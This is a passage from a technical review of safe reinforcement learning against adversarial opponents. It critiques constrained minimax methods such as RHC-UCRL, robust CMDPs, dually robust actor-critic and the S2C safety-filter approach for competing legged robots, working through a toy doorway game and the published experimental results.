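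$$\max_\pi\min_\nu\Big[J_r(\pi,\nu)-\lambda\max\big(0,\;J_c(\pi,\nu)-d\big)\Big].$$

The constraint requires a utility to stay above a threshold, which is equivalent to keeping a cost below a threshold with the signs reversed. The multiplier is high and stays fixed during training.

With a high $\lambda$, the single opponent in this formula threatens both the constraint and the reward. If it can push the agent's cost substantially over the limit, it does, since the penalty outweighs any reward the agent gains. If the agent prevents this, the penalty is zero and the opponent can only try to lower the reward.

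In the doorway variant with a limit of 0.3, when $\lambda$ is above about 0.14, $1.1-0.7\lambda$ is below 1 and the opponent blocks an agent that always pushes. For any $\lambda$ above 1.1, the penalised problem has the correct solution, worth 0.598. An ordinary multiplier can't be set arbitrarily high, because it penalises every push, even those within the limit. At $\lambda=30$, the agent would switch to the side route and earn 0.4.

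The agent in RHC-UCRL doesn't know how the world responds to its actions. It knows the reward and cost functions, and must learn a function $f$ that gives the next state from the current state and both players' actions, apart from random noise. Each episode goes as follows:

1. The algorithm fits a model to all the data so far, with a range of error around each prediction.
2. It picks the agent's policy with the best worst-case score, using the most favourable predictions within the range.
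3. It picks the opponent's policy that gives the lowest score against this agent, using the least favourable predictions.
4. It plays the two policies against each other and adds the result to the data.

The agent tries actions whose effects are uncertain because it predicts favourable outcomes, and the resulting data narrow the range of possible effects. It is equally optimistic about its costs, so it may well exceed its cost limit early in training. The method therefore suits a simulator better than a real road.

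### What the bounds promise

After $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, with high probability, regret and total violation are at most of the order of

$$R_T:\;(L_r+\lambda L_u)\,B,\qquad V_T:\;(1+\alpha)\,L_u\,B,\qquad\text{where}\quad B=(C\beta_T)^H\sqrt{H^3\,T\,\Gamma_T}.$$

Here $L_r$ and $L_u$ measure how sharply reward and cost change with the state and the actions, $\beta_T$ sets the width of the error range, and $\Gamma_T$ measures how hard the environment is to learn. $C$ is at least 1 and grows as the next state, the model's uncertainty and both policies become more sensitive to small changes. $V_T$ is stricter than many measures in the CMDP literature because slack in one episode can't offset violations in another.

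The theorem assumes that the true $f$ always lies within the model's error range, that everything in the problem varies continuously, and that some policy complies against every opponent. It also restricts both players to deterministic policies. In the doorway variant with a limit of 0.3, a deterministic agent can't push at all, so its guarantee returns to 0.4.

The factor $C^H$ makes the bounds too large to be numerically useful for long episodes. With $C=2$ and 50 steps, it is about $10^{15}$. Ganguly and colleagues point out that the bounds for the algorithm's unconstrained version contain the same exponential factor.

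The bounds also grow faster with $T$ than the square root suggests. The theorem sets $\lambda=T^\kappa$, with $\kappa$ between 0 and ½. The regret bound contains $\lambda$ as a factor, so it grows like $T^{1/2+\kappa}$ even if all the other terms stay constant. The $\alpha$ in the violation bound includes an excess of order $1/\lambda$ in every episode, which adds up to $T^{1-\kappa}$. Raising $\kappa$ therefore tightens the violation bound but loosens the regret bound. At $\kappa=\tfrac14$ both grow like $T^{3/4}$, so after a million episodes the per-episode averages have shrunk by a factor of about 32, compared with 1,000 under square-root growth.

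### Meeting a new opponent

Regret in this theorem compares worst-case rewards, so it covers every opponent in the class. The violation adds up the excess cost against only the opponents that the algorithm chose in step 3, so a reader might suspect the familiar problem of an agent that complies only against its training partners.

The algorithm's choice of opponents gives more protection than that. Write $e(\nu)$ for the excess cost that opponent $\nu$ causes under the least favourable predictions, and $\nu_t$ for the opponent chosen in episode $t$. Since $\nu_t$ gives the lowest score, any other opponent $\nu'$ satisfies

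$$J_r(\nu_t)-\lambda e(\nu_t)\le J_r(\nu')-\lambda e(\nu'),\qquad\text{so}\qquad e(\nu')\le e(\nu_t)+\frac{R_{\max}}{\lambda},$$

where the $J_r$ terms also use the least favourable predictions and $R_{\max}$ is the most reward an episode can bring. A new opponent can therefore cause only slightly more excess than the one from training, provided $\lambda$ is large. The term $e(\nu_t)$ is at most the excess measured in training plus the model's error on the states that training visited, and the theorem's proof controls both. Ganguly and colleagues don't state this result, but it follows from their construction. On average over the episodes, the bound on violations extends to every opponent in the class.

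The value of this guarantee depends on how large the extra term is relative to the cost limit. In one experiment by Ganguly and colleagues, the largest possible reward is about 500 and $\lambda$ is 30, so the extra term is about 17, on a cost limit of 30. The argument also holds only if $\nu_t$ is the true worst case. Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that the optimisation in steps 2 and 3 is hard to solve directly, and in practice they search for both policies by gradient steps on neural networks. If the search misses an attack, a new opponent may find it. The guarantee also covers an average over episodes, so we can infer little from it about any single policy, such as the last one, which designers usually deploy.

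### Two experiments and a claim to be first

Ganguly and colleagues test RHC-UCRL against RH-UCRL, the version without a constraint, on two standard balancing tasks. In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, while the adversary disturbs the speeds of the cart and pole. The cost is the cart's distance from the centre, with a limit of 30. RHC-UCRL approached the maximum reward of 500 after around 4,000 episodes and stayed under the limit. RH-UCRL earned slightly less reward and persistently exceeded the limit from about episode 1,000.

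In Pendulum, each step in which the pendulum drops below a height of 0.7 incurs a cost of 1. The constraint kept RHC-UCRL's cost in the safe range but reduced its reward compared with the unconstrained version, which was unsafe throughout the evaluation.

In both results, an agent with a penalty on cost incurs less cost than an agent without one, as expected. A comparison with a constrained agent trained without an adversary would have shown what the minimax part adds. The tests also didn't freeze the agent and train a new attacker to maximise its cost. The multipliers were set by hand to 30 and 50, not by the $T^\kappa$ rule that the theorem needs. With a fixed multiplier, the excess of order $1/\lambda$ per episode never shrinks.

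Taken broadly, the claim by Ganguly and colleagues to be the first to study constrained learning against an adversary is wrong. In 2023, Li and colleagues' work on dual robustness had already defined safety as something an agent must maintain against an adversary that acts on the system. In the same year, Ding and colleagues proved bounds on both regret and violation in a zero-sum game with a shared cost limit, although the players can't affect each other's states. Ganguly and colleagues cite neither work. Their bounds on regret and violation do appear to be the first for a setting where the opponent influences the next state and the agent has to learn the environment.

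### Robust CMDPs

An older line of work, the robust CMDP, replaces the opponent with a set $\mathcal U$ of possible transition models. The agent maximises its worst-case reward over $\mathcal U$ while keeping its worst-case cost over $\mathcal U$ within the limit. The models don't have to represent an adversary. For a car, they might cover every level of grip between dry asphalt and ice.

In a robust formulation, the model that is worst for reward may not be the one that is worst for cost. In a CMDP with a single model, reward minus $\lambda$ times cost is itself a reward, and the standard proof of strong duality depends on this. When the worst models differ, the two terms are evaluated under different models, and no single reward function represents their difference.

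*Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) shows that the Lagrangian method can fail even when strong duality holds. In an example with two models, there is a policy at which shifting towards another action improves the objective in one model but increases the constraint cost in the other, and the two gradients cancel. A method that follows the sum of the gradients gets stuck there, although a much better policy exists. With a discount factor of 0.9, the loss is at least 1.7 out of a highest possible total of 10.

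Their alternative, the epigraph method, never adds the gradients. In terms of reward, it sets a target $y$ and looks for a policy that makes the larger of two shortfalls as small as possible:

$$\min_\pi\;\max\Big\{\,y-\min_{P\in\mathcal U}J_r(\pi,P),\;\;\max_{P\in\mathcal U}J_c(\pi,P)-d\Big\}.$$

If the result is zero or less, some policy meets both the target and the limit, so the method raises $y$. Otherwise it lowers $y$. In the doorway variant with a limit of 0.3, a search between 0.4 and 1 would try 0.7 (too high), 0.55 (achievable), 0.625 (too high), 0.5875 (achievable) and so on, converging on 0.598. At each step the policy follows only the gradient of the larger shortfall.

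The paper originally claimed that this finds a near-optimal policy in a number of evaluations that grows as $\varepsilon^{-4}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error. An erratum withdraws that claim. The reformulation is sound, but following gradients may not solve its inner problem.

Gradient descent on a robust problem can get trapped near a poor policy, even when the problem has no constraints. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) show this in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* with an example that has three states, two actions and two transition models. Always choosing one action has a worst-case cost of 0.505, while always choosing the other has a worst-case cost of 0.1. Yet every small change to the first policy raises its worst-case cost, so gradient descent that starts there stays nearby. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision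 Processes* (2025) independently reports such traps in unconstrained robust problems.

Kitamura and colleagues (2026) prove that finding even an approximately optimal policy in a robust CMDP can be NP-hard, so better algorithms can't remove the difficulty in general. The result holds even when the worst transition can be chosen separately for each state and action, which is the structure that makes unconstrained robust problems easy.

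Gradient descent does work if each policy has a single worst-case model, but in games the policy the agent is looking for often violates this condition. A good minimax policy often leaves the opponent indifferent between two replies, so both are worst cases. For example, the policy worth 0.598 leaves the opponent indifferent between blocking and staying away.

Other recent methods avoid the search over targets. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) bounds the number of updates needed to reach a nearly optimal policy that meets the limit, given a nominal model. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) extends the theory to long-run average costs, and notes that the search over targets needs a lot of data and can fail when the value estimates are noisy. Unless P = NP, no such method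 can be fast on every robust CMDP, so a guarantee of speed must exclude the hard cases by assumption, leave the slow computation inside each update, or be wrong.

Proofs in this field can be wrong. Badger, Huang and Petrik (2026) show in *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs* that a well-known algorithm from 1991 can loop forever in small games, despite a published proof that it converges.

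### Can a set of models stand in for an opponent?

Ganguly and colleagues argue that fixed sets of models can't capture an opponent that reacts to the agent's policy. Whether this is true depends on how the designer builds the set. As shown earlier, an agent that faces a fixed opponent policy $\nu$ has a one-player problem with averaged transition probabilities $P_\nu$. Collecting $P_\nu$ for every possible $\nu$ gives a set that represents the opponent exactly. (If rewards and costs depend directly on the opponent's action, each model needs its own versions of those too.)

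Such a set covers opponents that react to the agent's policy, because the worst case is taken after that policy is fixed. It also covers opponents that change their behaviour during a run, as long as the agent's policy depends only on the current state. An opponent that only tries to raise the agent's cost, or only tries to lower its reward, then faces an ordinary Markov decision process, where some memoryless policy does as much damage as any other policy.

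The shape of the set also depends on what the opponent can see. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) relates two common kinds of set to two kinds of game. In an *s-rectangular* set, the worst transition probabilities can be chosen independently for each state, but not for each action within a state. This matches an opponent that moves at the same time as the agent. In an *sa-rectangular* set, they can also be chosen independently for each action, which matches an opponent that sees the agent's action first. In the earlier state where each player picks left or right and the agent fails if the picks match, an agent that tosses a coin survives a step half the time under the s-rectangular set but always fails under the sa-rectangular one. Using an sa-rectangular set for simultaneous moves therefore makes the agent too pessimistic.

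The criticism does fit the sets that researchers most often use, which Badger and colleagues describe as all models within a certain distance of a nominal one. In the doorway game, suppose past data show blocks in 20 per cent of rounds, and the designer allows the probabilities of being blocked and not blocked to change by a total of 0.2. The set then contains blocking rates from 10 to 30 per cent. An agent that always pushes stays within a cost limit of 0.3 in all these models, but an opponent that always blocks raises its cost to 1. To include that opponent, the designer would have to allow a total change of 1.6. The designer could justify so large a figure only by knowing what the opponent can do, not by pointing to statistical error in past data.

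### Adversaries that attack only the reward

The most widely used kind of minimax training has no cost limit. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto et al., 2017) trains a simulated robot together with an adversary that pushes on chosen parts of its body, such as its feet. The adversary's reward is the negative of the robot's, and each learns in turn while the other is held fixed. The aim was to prepare robots for differences between simulation and reality, not for rivals. Over 50 training runs per task, robots trained this way earned more reward on average than ordinary ones in four of the five tasks, even when tested without an adversary.

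An agent trained this way in the doorway game learns to take the fast route and push, which earns at least 1 against every opponent. Its cost against a blocker is 1, and nothing in training discourages this. An ordinary cost penalty for the agent alone would not fix the 1.1 variant, because the adversary would still have no reason to block and the penalty would never apply.

Later versions mostly try to make training more stable. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) find that strong adversaries keep knocking the robot into positions it cannot recover from, where it learns little. Their method, RACER, penalizes the adversary when the robot is already in a risky state, for example with its body low and close to falling. After training, they froze each robot and trained a new adversary against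 it. On a running task, the RACER robots scored 300 on average, compared with 258 for robots trained with the 2017 method. RACER came first on all four tasks, but the gap on the running task could be due to chance, since there were only five runs each and the standard deviations were about 50.

RACER's adjustment may be wrong for an agent with a cost limit. It weakens the adversary in the states where a saboteur would attack hardest, so the agent gets less practice at avoiding violations when it is close to one. Simply reversing the adjustment doesn't solve the problem. In experiments, strengthening attacks in risky states made training much less stable and made the robots perform worse.

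### The price of guarding against malice

Most rivals want to win and don't care whether the agent breaks a rule, so an agent that guards against a malicious opponent can give up reward unnecessarily. In the 1.1 variant, a rival that minimises reward never blocks an agent that always pushes, so that agent earns 1 and incurs no constraint cost. Against a rival that stays away, the minimax agent with a limit of 0.3 earns 0.598. It loses 0.402 per round by guarding against blocks that the rival had no wish to make.

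This comparison assumes that the rival takes the agent's policy as given. But if the agent retreats once its costs rise, a far-sighted rival has a reason to block. It would lose 0.1 for each of a few blocks, and afterwards it would face an agent that earns about 0.6 instead of 1. A rival that only wants to win can therefore act like a saboteur. The objection is strongest for rivals that don't plan that far ahead or don't know that the agent has a limit.

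A wide enough class of opponents may also leave the agent with no compliant policy. A car in traffic can't rule out a collision with a driver determined to ram it. Pinto and colleagues make the same point about reward, noting that an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the robot from doing its task. The theorem for RHC-UCRL assumes that a compliant policy exists, so it doesn't apply when there is none. The algorithm would still return a policy, and the designer would have to check the remaining penalty to see that the policy doesn't comply.

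The usual reply is to restrict the opponents. Pinto and colleagues limit the adversary's force, and robust CMDPs limit the distance from a nominal model. In the original doorway game with a limit of 0.3, suppose the designer assumes that the opponent blocks no more than a certain share of the time:

| Assumed maximum share of blocks | Guaranteed reward under the assumption | Cost if the opponent always blocks |
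|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.58 | 0.3 |
| 60% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 30% | 1 | 1 |

Stronger assumptions about the rival let the agent earn more reward, but they also lead to larger constraint violations if they are wrong. A physical limit, such as the top speed of the rival's car, is a good basis for an assumption, but a habit is a poor one because the rival can change it after learning that the agent relies on it.

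Some uncertainty sets limit how often things can go wrong instead of how badly. Grand-Clément covers a family of them under the name "lightning does not strike twice". In the ten-round doorway game with a total budget of 3, an agent that assumes the opponent will block at most three times can push through every block and earn 1 per round. The earlier policy, which stops pushing when the budget runs out, earns only 0.58 per round if the blocks come in the first three rounds. But if the opponent blocks every round, the agent that assumed at most three blocks incurs a cost of 10, while the earlier policy stays within budget.

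An agent can also adapt to how its opponent plays, as the agents in the repeated games did to earn more against opponents that were not the worst possible. This works in the original doorway game even with a cost limit of zero. Suppose that over 100 rounds the agent takes the fast route until it is first blocked, yields in that round, and takes the side route from then on. Against an opponent that never blocks, it earns 1 per round instead of the side route's 0.4. Against one that always blocks, it earns nothing in the first round and 0.4 in each of the others, an average of 0.396. It risks losing 0.004 per round for a possible gain of 0.6, and it never incurs a cost. An opponent could block once to scare the agent off, but the agent can try the fast route again from time to time, losing 0.4 each time it is blocked.

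Adapting carries little risk here because the agent can find out what the opponent is like without risking a violation. In the four-state game from the section on safe sets, the agent can find out whether the opponent will press only by leaving A. If the opponent does press, it can then force a failure, so the agent learns this too late to adapt. A merging car can usually test the other driver safely by edging towards a gap and braking if the driver closes it, as long as it starts braking while still inside its robust safe set.

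## Does separating safety from winning make an agent harder to exploit?

In the minimax constrained problem, one policy must handle two different worst-case opponents at once. With a hard constraint, a designer can handle them one at a time. The agent first learns to stay safe against an opponent that only tries to cause a violation. This gives the robust safe set and the safe actions for each state in it. The agent then learns to win using only those actions.

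The split also removes a mathematical obstacle, which is that under an average limit, the set of permitted policies changes with the opponent. The list of safe actions is the same for every opponent because it already accounts for every move the opponent could make. An agent that keeps to the list satisfies the constraint automatically, so it only has to solve an ordinary zero-sum game, with no multiplier that could drift too low.

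The restriction to hard constraints lowers what an agent can guarantee. In the doorway game with an average limit of 0.3, an agent that never pushes can guarantee only 0.4, not 0.58. To use its allowance, it would have to track how much remains, as in the ten-round version.

### Two policies and two adversaries

Li and colleagues built this split into an algorithm in 2023, for a zero-sum game in which only the agent has a constraint. A safety policy tries only to avoid violations, and a task policy tries to earn reward. The exact version covers games with finitely many states and no randomness in the environment. It repeats four steps:

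1. For every state and pair of actions, compute the smallest safety margin that will occur if the agent follows its current safety policy and the opponent does its worst.
2. Change the safety policy so that it picks the action with the best such margin.
3. Compute what the task policy earns against the opponent that is worst for reward.
4. Wherever the safety policy can guarantee safety, change the task policy to the best mixture of safe actions. Everywhere else, copy the safety policy.

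The four-state game shows how the second step can produce a tie. Suppose the safety policy initially chooses to go at A, and the margins are 1 at A, B and C and −1 at F. If the opponent presses, going leads to F. Staying for one step and then following the same policy also leads to F, so both actions score −1 and the algorithm has no basis for choosing between them. A discount factor breaks the tie by giving later failures less weight. With a factor of 0.9, going scores −0.62 and staying scores −0.458, so the policy switches to staying, which then scores 1.

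Discounting can also make the algorithm classify a state as safe when failure is unavoidable but far away. With a discount factor of 0.9, a state $n$ moves before an unavoidable failure scores $1-2\times0.9^n$, which is above zero when $n$ is 7 or more, so the algorithm would classify it as safe. With a factor of 0.99, this happens only when the failure is at least 69 moves away. Li and colleagues assume the factor is close enough to 1 for the error not to matter.

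Both policies provably converge to the best possible ones. The safety scores also provably never fall from one round to the next, so the set of states that the agent can defend never shrinks. If training stops early, the exact algorithm therefore leaves the agent too cautious but still safe.

For larger problems, Li and colleagues use a neural-network version called dually robust actor-critic (DRAC). It trains a safety adversary to cause violations and a performance adversary to lower reward. At each step of data collection, a randomly chosen adversary disturbs the agent. Because the agent can no longer list its safe actions, DRAC goes back to Lagrange multipliers, using a network to set one for each state, up to a maximum. It therefore discourages unsafe actions without ruling them out.

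The experiments used a pole balanced on a cart, a car on a track and a two-legged walker. On the cart, the adversary could push half as hard as the agent, and on the track its range was a quarter of the agent's. A Lagrangian method and a method that computed a safe set without allowing for disturbances both stayed safe without disturbances, but not under attack. Methods that only added a bonus for staying safe violated the constraints heavily even without an adversary.

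DRAC stayed safe with no adversary, against a safety adversary, and against a performance adversary. So did a simpler version trained against only the safety adversary, but DRAC earned considerably more reward. These results suggest that the safety adversary was enough for safety and the performance adversary mainly improved the reward.

However, the attackers in these tests had trained alongside DRAC, so DRAC had practised against them, unlike the other methods. Li and colleagues did not freeze each agent and train a new attacker against it, so the results don't show how DRAC would do against an opponent trained to exploit its remaining weaknesses.

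### When the agent has to discover what is safe

In the same year, Xiong and colleagues extended their step-wise method to a game in which the adversary tries to push the agent into unsafe states and reduce its reward. Again, only the agent has a constraint. The agent plays the mixture of safe actions that earns the most reward against the adversary's most damaging reply. To find this mixture, the algorithm sets the payoff of every unsafe action to minus infinity and solves the resulting zero-sum game.

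As in the single-agent version, the algorithm treats every action as safe until experience shows otherwise. Suppose there are $S$ states, $A$ actions for the agent, $B$ for the adversary and $H$ steps per episode. After $T$ steps, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors, the regret and total violation are at most of the order of

$$H^3\sqrt{SABT}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{ST}+S^2ABH^2.$$

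The last term comes from transitions the agent has not seen before. There are at most $S^2ABH$ of these, one for each combination of step, state, actions and next state, and each can spoil one episode of $H$ steps. An opponent can hold back a new transition until it does the most damage, but it can use each only once.

The agent may violate its safety constraint many times while it learns. With 100 states, five actions for each player and 20 steps per episode, the last term of the bound on total violation is 100 million. Each step adds at most 1 to the total, so the bound is no tighter than the number of steps until the agent has taken more than 100 million of them. A robot that must not fail needs to learn its safe actions in simulation first.

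### Making the filter part of the environment

A safety filter restricts an agent to safe actions without changing its learning algorithm. It checks each action that the agent proposes and replaces it if it could lead to a violation. A perfect filter $\phi$ meets two conditions in every state of the safe set:

$$\phi(s,a)\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)\ \text{for every }a,\qquad \phi(s,a)=a\ \text{whenever }a\in A_{\text{safe}}(s).$$

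It therefore blocks every unsafe action and leaves every safe one alone.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single agent trained with a perfect filter can, in the long run, earn as much reward as the best policy that never violates the constraint. The agent trains as if the filter were part of the environment, and the filter keeps its executed actions safe whatever policy it tries. The best safe policy remains available because the filter never changes that policy's actions.

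Researchers tested two learned filters on a simulated car that had to reach a goal between pillars or drive quickly around a circle inside walls. One filter used a neural network to estimate safety and let some violations through, but fewer than CPO or an ordinary learning method. The other simulated each proposed action followed by an emergency manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car could reach a state known to be safe, such as a standstill. It had no violations in five training runs per task. Agents trained with either filter earned at least as much reward as unfiltered agents.

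The perfect record depends on a stopped car being safe, which it is when the obstacles don't move. In a contest, an opponent can drive into a stopped car, so the filter also has to account for the opponent's moves.

### A game in which a violation loses

In September 2026, Wu and colleagues took the filter into two-player contests with a method called Safety to Competence (S2C). They call their model a safety-critical Markov game. Each player $i$ has a solo margin $g^i(s^i)$, such as its distance from the edge of the field, and a coupled margin $g^{i,c}(s^1,s^2)$, such as its distance from the other player. The player violates its constraint if either margin is negative:

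$$\min\{g^i(s^i),\,g^{i,c}(s^1,s^2)\}<0.$$

A violation ends the game, and the player at fault loses. Both players may have negative margins in a collision, so the rules must assign fault to exactly one of them. The loser receives $-\rho$ and the winner $+\rho$, which keeps the game zero-sum; otherwise, a collision could be bad for both players. The zero-sum game has a value under the standard conditions, so exploitability has its usual meaning.

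Now give each player a perfect filter. The filtered game has the same rewards, but its transition probabilities are

$$P_\phi(\cdot\mid s,a^1,a^2)=P\big(\cdot\mid s,\phi^1(s,a^1),\phi^2(s,a^2)\big).$$

Wu and colleagues prove that if two policies form a Nash equilibrium of the filtered game, their filtered versions form an equilibrium of the original game with both players restricted to safe policies. An opponent who also keeps to safe actions therefore cannot exploit either filtered policy.

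To prove this, suppose one player could do better in the original game by switching to another safe policy. The filter leaves safe actions unchanged, so the player could have made the same switch in the filtered game and gained just as much. But in an equilibrium no player can gain by switching, so the better safe policy cannot exist.

### Careful opponents and careless ones

The doorway game with a limit of zero shows that the restriction to careful opponents matters a great deal. Suppose a collision counts as a violation for both players when the agent pushes into a blocking opponent. The agent's filter never lets it push, and the opponent's filter never lets it block, because that filter must account for every move the agent could make, including a push.

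| Agent's policy | Reward against a filtered opponent | Reward against an unfiltered opponent that blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Fast route, yield if blocked | 1 | 0 |
| Side route | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In the filtered game, the agent's best policy is to always take the fast route. This policy earns 1 and has zero exploitability, as the theorem implies. But an opponent without a filter can block and reduce the agent's payoff to 0, so the same policy has an exploitability of 0.4 in the original game, as calculated earlier.

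The agent's filter prevents every collision in both cases. It also lets the opponent block more safely, like a pedestrian who is sure that an automated car will stop.

A safe policy may also fall short of the best play that the rules allow. Suppose a robot will lose a race unless it dives for the line, and the dive is equally likely to end in a win or a fall. A fall counts as a defeat, so diving raises the robot's chance of winning from zero to a half. A perfect safety filter forbids the dive, but an unfiltered rival in the same position could attempt it.

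### Training the robots

Wu and colleagues tested S2C on their touchdown game, a race between two four-legged robots on a field 5.2 metres long and 3 metres wide. A robot can lose at once by falling, leaving the field or being at fault in a collision.

Building a filter for such a robot is difficult. According to *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2025), existing filters for legged robots rely on simplified models that cover only part of the robot's range of movement. These filters tend to restrict the robot's agility too much and can still fail when something pushes it out of normal conditions.

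S2C learns its filter in a first stage of training, which ignores the race. The robot tries to stay safe while an adversary tries to make it fail. This produces a fallback policy for emergencies and a critic network that scores how safe each action is. If the task policy later chooses an action that the critic scores as unsafe, the filter searches for the closest acceptable action and uses the fallback if it finds none.

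The test for an acceptable action comes from *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026). A control barrier function limits how quickly a system may approach the edge of its safe set, so the filter corrects it gradually. Most earlier versions that allowed for disturbances covered only part of the robust safe set. The paper proves that the exact safety value covers all of it, and replaces the usual model of the robot's movements with a learned critic. Even with an exact critic, such a filter may slow the robot when a faster approach would have been safe, so it isn't perfect in the theorem's sense.

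In the second stage, two robots, each with a filter, learn to win by playing each other. In about a third of the games, a robot instead faces an opponent from a pool of earlier versions, with a preference for opponents it beats about half the time. The task policy receives no information about the filter and no penalty when the filter steps in. It learns to avoid unnecessary corrections only because they make it lose games.

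Li and colleagues had warned against computing safety completely before learning the task. When the critic is a neural network, it learns from one set of situations and the task policy later visits others, where the critic's scores may be wrong. S2C accepts this risk to make its second stage simpler.

### Tournament results

The comparison included four methods that train an agent on safety and the task together. Early termination ends a training episode when the agent commits a violation, the reward penalty subtracts points for a violation, and CPO and the Lagrangian method impose a cost limit. Wu and colleagues also tested each method with S2C's filter added after training. Each of the nine entries played 31,200 simulated games.

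| Method | Win rate, as trained | Safe rate, as trained | Win rate, filter added later | Safe rate, filter added later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C (filter in training and play) | 76.5% | 90.0% | – | – |
| Early termination | 56.0% | 84.2% | 51.3% | 87.6% |
| Reward penalty | 52.8% | 75.9% | 53.5% | 89.2% |
| CPO | 37.6% | 65.3% | 40.5% | 84.3% |
| Lagrangian | 37.2% | 69.1% | 44.6% | 91.5% |

The safe rate is the share of games in which the robot did not violate its constraints. Without the filter, CPO and the Lagrangian method did worst on both measures and violated constraints in about a third of their games.

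Fewer violations mean fewer automatic defeats, but this explains only part of S2C's lead. With the filter added, the Lagrangian robot was slightly safer than S2C but won only 44.6 per cent of its games. It stayed safe but failed to win in at least 46.9 per cent of its games, compared with at least 13.5 per cent for S2C.

Adding the filter after training raised every safe rate in the table but changed the win rates by at most 7.4 percentage points. Wu and colleagues explain that these robots had not learned to work with the filter, so they kept proposing unsafe actions and the filter kept interrupting them. The same problem arises in the doorway game when a filter that forbids pushing is added to an agent that has learned to take the fast route and push. It becomes the agent that always yields, and a blocker then takes away its entire reward. An agent that had trained with the filter against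 blockers would have learned to take the side route.

The late filter did more harm in a second game, in which one robot attacks a line and the other defends it. The filter lowered early termination's win rate from 68.1 to 46.0 per cent and the Lagrangian method's from 63.0 to 49.5. It also lowered the reward penalty's win rate by almost 10 points, but raised CPO's by 8. S2C won 77.5 per cent of these games, with a safe rate of 87.9 per cent. Its lead over early termination is less certain than in the symmetric game, because early termination's win rate had a standard deviation of 12.5 points across five training runs.

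### How much exploitability did the tournament measure?

Wu and colleagues estimated each robot's exploitability in the symmetric game by measuring the net win rate of its strongest opponent in the tournament. Net win rate is the share of wins minus the share of losses. The strongest opponent had a net win rate of 0.11 against S2C, compared with 0.54 to 0.75 against the other methods. If there were no draws, a rate of 0.11 means winning 55.5 per cent of games, and 0.54 means winning 77 per cent.

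The comparison favours S2C because the pool of opponents includes S2C itself. Each baseline's score is therefore at least the margin by which S2C beats it. S2C's average win rate is 76.5 per cent, which makes the average margin about 0.53 if there are no draws, so S2C alone could account for much of the baselines' high scores. S2C faced no stronger method. The scores confirm that S2C won the tournament, but they are weaker evidence about exploitability than the gap between 0.11 and 0.54 suggests.

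None of the opponents was trained specifically to beat a frozen S2C policy either. The earlier experiments with Laser Tag and Go showed that a newly trained attacker can often beat an agent that does well against every opponent in its training pool. S2C's score of 0.11 is therefore a lower bound on its true exploitability.

Wu and colleagues note that half of the methods in the comparison had no filter, and conclude that S2C is hard to exploit even for reckless opponents. The opponents without a filter did go beyond what the theorem covers, since nothing restricted them to safe actions. But every robot in the tournament lost the game if it caused a violation, such as a collision, so even these opponents had learned to avoid violations.

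S2C's own filter was also far from perfect, as S2C violated its constraints in one game out of ten. A perfect filter would have kept the safe rate at 100 per cent from any safe starting position, whatever the opponent did. Wu and colleagues leave open what can be guaranteed when the filter and the policies are only approximate. The violation rate might be much higher against an opponent that could learn where the filter fails and steer the robot there.

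### Ten trials against a human

Wu and colleagues then had real robots play the attack-and-defence game against a person. Each method had ten trials in each role.

| Method | Attacks that reached the line | Attacks without a violation | Defences that held until time ran out | Defences without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Early termination | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Reward penalty | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
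| CPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Lagrangian | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

The CPO defender never violated its safety constraints, but it also never successfully defended the line. It crossed the field without contesting the human's run, much like the doorway agent that always yields. Ranking agents by safety alone would have put it first. The CPO attacker violated its constraints in every trial.

S2C did best at both tasks, but ten trials are too few to measure its success rate precisely. Seven successes out of ten are consistent with a true rate from about 35 to 93 per cent. The attacking results also don't establish that S2C is better than early termination. If the two were equally good, S2C would still do at least this much better by chance in about one comparison out of three.

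The human moved fastest against S2C in both roles, averaging 2.14 metres per second when defending and 2.40 when attacking. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that S2C coped with harder opposition. That is plausible, but a person may not need to run fast to beat a weak robot. A person also has good reasons to avoid running into a robot, whatever the rules of the game.

### When the opponent is free to collide

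A perfect filter would keep the agent safe even if the opponent faced no penalty for collisions, because the agent's safe actions already account for every move the opponent could make. S2C's first training stage reflects this by training the adversary only to make the robot fail. The weakness is in the second stage, where the robot learns to win against opponents whose own filters restrict their actions.

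In theory, the designer can fix this by filtering only the agent and leaving its training opponent unrestricted. The proof still works, because the filter doesn't alter any safe policy the agent switches to, and the opponent has the same options with and without the filter. The agent's equilibrium policy then guarantees as much as any safe policy can against an unrestricted opponent. Wu and colleagues don't state this version, but it is essentially the one-sided game that both Li and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues had already studied.

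In the doorway game, this training would lead the agent to take the side route, earning 0.4 against every opponent instead of 1 against careful ones and 0 against a blocker. Opponents could no longer exploit the agent, but the one-sided constraint would still put it at a disadvantage.

On a small field, an opponent that is as fast as the robot and free to ram it might eventually corner it. If so, the robust safe set is empty, no perfect filter exists and the theorem doesn't apply. A learned filter would still choose the action it scored as safest, but that action might only delay the collision.

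The touchdown game's fault rule gives the robot some protection, since an opponent that charges into a stationary robot loses. But S2C's coupled margin measures only distance, so the filter acts to prevent every collision, including those that would win the robot the game. An opponent that knows this can charge and expect the robot to move aside. This tactic would be much riskier if the filter prevented only collisions that were the robot's fault. The robot would then have to hold its position and sometimes be hit, which is easier to accept in a simulation than with a person on the field.
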